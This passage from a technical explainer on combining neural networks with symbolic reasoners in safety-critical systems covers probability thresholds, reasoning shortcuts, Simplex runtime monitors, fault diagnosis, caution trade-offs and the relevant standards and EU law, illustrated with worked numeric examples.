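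The learning step is also sensitive to bad data. Renaming a sensor or repeating an example leaves the learned rules unchanged, but reversing the label on a single example can produce entirely different ones. Some versions tolerate mislabelled examples by allowing rules that don't fit every example, but those rules may violate a requirement that the engineer supplied only through examples. More modestly, the program can propose rules from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour for engineers to read and correct. The corrected rules can serve as a specification for a neural network, which would otherwise have none.

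## Combining the two and choosing an architecture

An engineer rarely has to choose between a neural network and a symbolic reasoner for a whole system. Recognising a pedestrian in a camera image takes a neural network, while "stop for pedestrians" is easy to write as a rule. Most combined systems follow one of four patterns, and each has its own weak point.

### A network that perceives and a reasoner that decides

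In the most common pattern, a network turns raw data into symbols and a reasoner applies rules to them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified driving task as an example. From a dashcam image, the network estimates a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. The rule is that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If the estimates are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability that the car must stop is 0.92.

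An engineer can change the rule without retraining the network, and can trace each decision to the symbols behind it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes that this trace doesn't explain how the network produced the symbols. The weak point is therefore the connection between the two parts, where the program can discard the network's uncertainty or the symbols can mean something other than their names suggest.

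### Turning 0.7 into "true"

Most of the reasoners in earlier sections accept facts, not probabilities. The easiest way to connect a neural network to such a reasoner is to pass on every symbol with a probability above 0.5 as "true" and the rest as "false".

Suppose a car may turn left if the road is clear, the light is green and the crossing is empty, and the network gives each condition a probability of 0.7. After the cut-off, the reasoner receives all three as true and validly concludes that the car may turn. If the conditions are independent, the chance that they all hold is only 0.7³, or 34 per cent. The cut-off also turns a pedestrian with probability 0.2 into "no pedestrian", although a one-in-five chance of a pedestrian is a good reason to brake. If a contradiction appears later, a truth maintenance system can't distinguish a fact to which the network gave a probability of 0.51 from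 one to which it gave 0.99, so it may withdraw the wrong one.

An "unknown" value avoids the worst of this. The program might pass on "true" only at 0.99 or above, "false" only at 0.01 or below, and "unknown" in between. The pedestrian's presence is then unknown, and a rule that lets the car go only when the crossing is known to be empty keeps the car still. This works with an ordinary answer set program, but the car will abstain more often. Small doubts can still add up, because a conclusion that needs 100 independent facts, each with probability 0.99, holds only 37 per cent of the time.

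The alternative is to pass on the probabilities and use a reasoner that can combine them. Marra and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. The chance of both is the product, 0.14, only if the events are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anything from 0 to 0.2. For the left turn, the range is 0.1 to 0.7. Symbols from one dark image are unlikely to be independent, so a conservative reasoner would keep the whole range.

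Exact calculation can be slow. A fuller version of the driving task has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which gives about two million combinations. Engineers can compile the rules in advance into a form that is quick to evaluate, but that form may grow exponentially in size. Marra and colleagues also describe methods that calculate a lower and an upper bound and gradually narrow the gap between them. If a car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1 per cent, it can brake as soon as the lower bound passes 1 per cent.

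A probability still doesn't distinguish missing data from contradictory data. A value of 0.5 could mean that mud covers the camera, or that the camera and the lidar disagree. Belnap's logic gives these cases separate values, "neither" and "both". A designer who uses probabilities should therefore send the state of the sensors along with them.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Training data for such systems usually record the correct action for each image but not the objects in it, because labelling every object is expensive. The network therefore learns its symbols only through the actions they lead to. This can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives correct outputs and satisfies every rule, but its symbols have the wrong meanings.

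In the driving task, a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still gets every driving decision right in training, because the car has to stop for both. Marconato and colleagues then add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency with a pedestrian ahead, the network reports "red light, no pedestrian", and the car drives on. As in the previous section's path task, the reasoner has applied correct rules to misleading symbols.

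*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) finds the number of shortcuts by counting every mapping from true symbols to learned ones that gives the right output on all the training examples. Suppose a network examines an airspeed sensor's signal and reports whether the sensor is iced and whether it is stuck, and a rule rejects the sensor if either is true. There are four true situations and four possible reports, so there are 4⁴ = 256 mappings. To give the right output, a mapping must send a healthy sensor to "neither" and each of the other three situations to any of the three remaining reports. That leaves 3³ = 27 mappings, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. More examples of the same kind can't rule out any shortcuts, because all 27 mappings already give the right output in every situation.

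A second task can rule out some mappings. If the network must also switch on a heater exactly when the sensor is iced, only four remain, and they differ in whether the network reports "stuck" for an iced sensor.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In the airspeed example, "iced" and "stuck" can swap places without changing which sensors the program rejects. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) examines when symmetries account for the alternatives. Symmetries don't account for all of them in this example, because the network could also report both faults whenever either is present.

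Marra and colleagues describe an even simpler shortcut. A network that sees three images of digits, and is told only that the first two digits must add up to the third, can satisfy that rule by labelling every image 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) calls this a constraint satisfaction shortcut. A network trained on the rule "healthy sensors agree" could likewise satisfy it by reporting that no sensor is healthy.

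The 2023 paper measured the effect with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and false reports. These are some of its results:

| Task and training | Score for outputs | Score for symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add two digits, 16 of the 100 possible pairs in training | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Choose driving actions, no labels for symbols | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Choose driving actions, with labels for symbols | 68.2 | 60.5 |

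The digit system almost always gave the correct sum, even though it misidentified nearly all the digits. The driving result is less extreme than it looks, because a network trained only to recognise the symbols scored just 60.3. Adding symbol labels raised the combined system's symbol score to that level but lowered its action score. An engineer who compared the two driving systems only by their actions would therefore choose the one that was worse at recognising symbols.

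Other remedies worked well on digits. Processing each digit separately reduced the share of systems with shortcuts from 83 to 100 per cent down to zero when the training data covered every pair, but it wasn't enough when the data covered only 16 pairs. In another test, systems that learned addition and multiplication together scored over 98 for symbols, while those that learned only addition scored about zero. A safety engineer can't assume these methods will work on street scenes, and should check each symbol against a labelled sample. The sample needs cases that distinguish the symbols, such as pedestrians crossing at a green light.

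### Rules in the training or the output layer

Engineers can also build the rules into the network. Scaraggi and colleagues list three ways: penalising violations during training, shaping the network's structure to match the rules, and converting the rules into numbers that the network trains on.

A common penalty, the semantic loss, is

−ln(probability that the network's symbols satisfy the rule)

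Suppose the correct action is to stop. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, the symbols satisfy the stopping rule with probability 0.92, and the penalty is 0.08. If it had assigned the red light a probability of only 0.1, the rule would be satisfied with probability 0.28 and the penalty would be 1.27, so training would push the estimates up. In operation the network runs alone, which is fast, but nothing prevents the network from breaking the rule on an unfamiliar image.

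An output layer enforces the rule on every input. Suppose the car must either go or stop, and the network gives "go" a probability of 0.6 and "stop" 0.7. Treated as independent, these give:

| Combination | Probability | After the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go and stop | 0.42 | 0 |
| Stop only | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Go only | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0 |

The layer removes the forbidden combinations and rescales the rest. The result obeys the rule, but it no longer shows that the network had put 54 per cent of its probability on combinations that can't occur, which could be a sign of conflicting inputs. A designer can keep this warning by sending the discarded share of the probability to a monitor.

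Both methods are vulnerable to reasoning shortcuts and depend on the rule being right. If the rule is wrong, an output layer will enforce that rule on every output.

### A learned controller with a monitor and a fallback

The Simplex architecture lets a system use an unverified controller. Engineers first used it to test new controllers and to upgrade those on running systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a run-time monitor that chooses between them. The high-performance controller, here a learned one, reads the sensors and proposes an action. The monitor allows the action if it finds that the safe controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the safe controller takes over.

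*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not perform the learned controller's task. For example, a car's fallback controller can brake to a halt without route data.

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still work. The car in the previous section's braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car can travel another 8 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor must switch with at least 48 metres left. If a wet road reduces the guaranteed braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, it must switch with at least 58 metres left.

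A weak guarantee for the fallback therefore restricts the learned controller, even if the network never makes a mistake. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) loosen this restriction by preparing several safe controllers and choosing among them as conditions change. For the car, this could mean using the 48-metre limit on dry roads and the 58-metre limit only on wet ones.

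*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to perception. A conventional program searches the lidar points for obstacles the network has missed. At distance x, it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the equipment. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it would detect anything at least 0.6 metres high at 40 metres, but might not detect a 0.3-metre tyre until it was 10 metres away. The car's top speed has to allow for this limit on detection.

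In an earlier version, the fallback braked to a full stop for an obstacle anywhere in view. Bansal and colleagues let the safety program use the network's lane markings. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, only releases the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Their guarantee assumes obstacles are not moving towards the car and every sensor works, so it doesn't cover missing or corrupted sensor data.

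### A monitor that reads the same sensor

Suppose a learned controller would make 100 dangerous errors without a monitor, 80 with good data and 20 because of a faulty sensor. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions when its own data are correct leaves 0.8 of the 80. If it reads the same faulty sensor, it misses all of the other 20. The total falls from 100 to 20.8, a fivefold improvement instead of a hundredfold one. If the monitor has its own sensor, and that sensor also fails in one in ten of the cases where the controller's does, the total falls to about 3.

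Better software in the monitor can't make up for this. In a draft paper, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to any monitor. Take an action that is safe in one state and dangerous in another. Then

a + b + d ≥ 1

where a is the chance that the monitor allows the action when it is dangerous, b is the chance that it refuses the action when it is safe, and d measures how well the monitor's data distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

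Extending the flaps might be safe at 130 knots and damaging at 250. Readings of 130, 130 and 250 can occur at either speed, and if they are equally likely at both, d is zero. A monitor that allows the flaps in 95 per cent of the safe cases must also allow them in at least 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. Another data source that raised d to 0.98 could reduce a + b to as little as 0.02. Without such a source, the designer can restrict the aircraft to actions that are safe at both speeds, such as holding pitch and thrust steady, or prove in advance that the dangerous state can't occur.

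The monitor and the controller can also share software. Bansal and colleagues prove that their guarantee fails if the safety program uses an output that also feeds the network it is checking. Suppose the safety program and the network share a learned lidar filter, and both the filter and the network's obstacle detector are faulty. If the filter's fault reaches the safety program one time in five, and the detector's fault reaches the driving plan half the time, the chance of failure rises from zero to 10 per cent.

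Lane detection is allowed because it doesn't feed the obstacle detector. But both may use the same camera, so a dirty lens could affect both. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover simultaneous faults in both.

Running the same program in two channels gives no protection from its design errors, as the Qantas A330 showed. *GURU* (2026) cites a similar problem in nuclear power, where the main concern about shared-cause failures is software faults present in every identical copy. The established defence there is to use different designs.

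### Learned predictions and consistency-based diagnosis

A diagnosis program needs predictions to compare with the readings, and small neural networks can supply them instead of equations. The networks learn to predict each signal from others, using only data from healthy operation. When a reading differs too much from its prediction, the program records a conflict among the parts that the prediction depends on and works out the diagnoses as before.

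Jung (2019), in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, tested this on a simulation of two connected water tanks, using seven networks trained without examples of faults. When the first tank leaked, two networks' predictions failed. Both depended on only two of the same parts, the water balance of that tank and the sensor for its outflow, so the method narrowed the fault to those two, one of which was correct. It could not narrow it further because a third network that should also have reacted didn't. A blockage gave a similar result, but two simulated faults are limited evidence.

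False alarms are the weak point. In the lone-dissenter case, [sensor three] explains both correct conflicts. If a bad prediction adds the false conflict {sensors one and two}, [sensor three] no longer explains all the conflicts. Each minimal diagnosis then contains two sensors, so it includes at least one healthy sensor. If ten independent tests each have a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.6 per cent.

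To prevent this, Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, train several networks for each prediction and compare their answers. Each test has three possible results:

- Out of range: the networks disagree too much with each other, so the program ignores the test.
- No conclusion: the networks agree, and the reading is close to their average.
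- Fault detected: the networks agree, and the reading is far from their average.

Suppose five networks predict 248, 249, 250, 251 and 252 knots for sensor three, and each estimates a typical error of 5 knots. Their combined typical error is √(25 + 2), or about 5.2. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the reading can differ from the average prediction by up to 2.576 times that, or 13 knots. A reading of 240 is inconclusive, and a reading of 130 indicates a fault. If the networks instead predict 180, 210, 250, 290 and 320, the flight is probably unlike anything in their training data, and the program shouldn't report a sensor fault. The method can still fail if all five networks make the same mistake, which can happen because they learned from the same data.

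A network can also help after the diagnosis. *Combining model-based diagnosis and data-driven anomaly classifiers for fault isolation*, by Jung, Ng and colleagues, describes a design for an engine. The failed tests might leave two possible diagnoses, a fault in the airflow sensor or faults in both pressure sensors. Classifiers trained on past faults then rank these by how many recent samples look like each one. If many samples look like neither, "unknown fault" ranks highly. The classifiers never remove a diagnosis, so a classifier's mistake can lower the true diagnosis in the ranking but can't eliminate it.

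### Five questions

The choice between these patterns depends mostly on what the system has to do. Asking the following questions in order helps, because an early answer can rule out designs that later answers would allow.

If the system has a safe state, meaning it can stop without harm, the designer can use a strict monitor and let the system abstain often. If it doesn't, as in flight, the designer needs a fallback that keeps the system running with less information.

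A short set of rules may be enough if the inputs can be written as facts, such as speeds, valve positions and timestamps. A system that takes in images or lidar scans needs a neural network because those inputs can't be written as facts, and it also needs a way to check what its symbols mean.

If there is a short list of faults known in advance, engineers can write fault modes or train a classifier. For unfamiliar faults, better choices are predictions learned from healthy data or a monitor that checks for danger directly, since the monitor can work without identifying the cause.

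If the system must respond quickly, a search for diagnoses may miss the deadline, so it should run in the background while something simpler, such as a vote or a small monitor, keeps control.

Somebody has to revise the rules when a sensor, a procedure or a law changes. If nobody will have the time or knowledge to do so, a large rule base will slowly become wrong, and a monitor with few rules is safer. A network needs maintenance too, because a new type of sensor can make its training data obsolete.

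Here is how the answers might look for three systems:

| Question | Airspeed in flight | Driverless taxi | Railway crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe state? | No | Usually, but stopping can block traffic or hurt someone | Yes, hold road traffic and trains |
| Inputs as facts? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faults known? | Mostly, if the list includes ice on several probes | No | Mostly |
| Time to respond | Under a second | Under a second | Several seconds |
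| Who maintains the rules? | Manufacturer | Operator, with frequent updates | Railway engineers, for decades |
| Reasonable design | Vote, check against a flight model, backup airspeed | Network for perception, rules for actions, monitor with its own sensor | Rules with an explicit "unknown" |

Diagnosis could run in the background in all three. The railway crossing has little need for a neural network unless it uses cameras to look for cars on the track.

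### Needless stops and silent failures

Two designs may both suit the job and still differ in how cautious they are. Suppose design A stops needlessly in 2 per cent of hours and fails silently once in a million hours. Design B stops needlessly in 0.1 per cent of hours but fails silently ten times as often. (These rates are only for illustration.)

| Per million hours | Design A | Design B |
| --- | --- | --- |
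| Needless stops | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Silent failures | 1 | 10 |

Design A has 19,000 more stops but 9 fewer silent failures, so it is better if one silent failure is worse than about 2,100 needless stops. If each stop costs 500 euros in delays, the break-even point is a little over a million euros per failure. That would normally justify A where failures kill people, but not where they ruin a batch of paint.

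The stops may be dangerous too. If one stop in 10,000 leads to an accident as bad as a silent failure, A has 3 such events per million hours (2 from stops and 1 silent failure) and B has 10.1. If one stop in 1,000 does, A has 21 and B has 11, so B is better. The break-even point is again one in 2,111. A design that suits a train may therefore not suit a car on a motorway, where stopping is more dangerous.

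The result also depends on the rate of silent failures, which is very hard to measure. An engineer can estimate the rate of needless stops within weeks. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that silent failures occur no more than once in a million hours, the system would have to run for about three million hours without one, which is 1,000 vehicles running day and night for four months. If A's monitor turned out to share a sensor with its controller, and A's true rate was 8 silent failures per million hours, the break-even point would rise from 2,111 stops to 9,500.

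### Standards and law

Current rules don't specify which of these patterns to use, but they affect the choice. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), the main functional-safety standard for cars, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Manufacturers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver can control it, and a higher rating requires stricter development. If a design relies on redundant parts, the standard calls for an analysis of failures that could affect them together. A monitor that shares its only sensor with the controller would be hard to defend in that analysis.

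A network can miss a pedestrian in a clear image even when its hardware and code are working as designed. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards of this kind, while ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It calls for a safety argument that covers the training data, the errors the model can make, and how the manufacturer will monitor the model in use. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has a lower status than a full international standard.

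Bansal and colleagues say that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable output from a learned component. Their proof about lane markings is an argument for an exception, and a manufacturer would still have to persuade an assessor to accept it.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and monitor whether the inputs stay within them. In November 2025, it proposed more formal specifications. *GURU* reports that SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, were still developing a joint process standard in 2026.

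The EU AI Act addresses bad inputs most directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. It mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It doesn't set a maximum failure rate or specify whether a system should answer or abstain when its inputs conflict.

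Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most of the vehicles discussed here. Cars, trains and civil aircraft come under their own EU safety laws. When lawmakers add rules on AI to those laws, the Act requires them to take its requirements for high-risk AI into account. Article 15 applies directly to some other safety-critical systems, such as AI used as a safety component in road-traffic management or the electricity supply.

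These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and sets two new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including traffic management and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.
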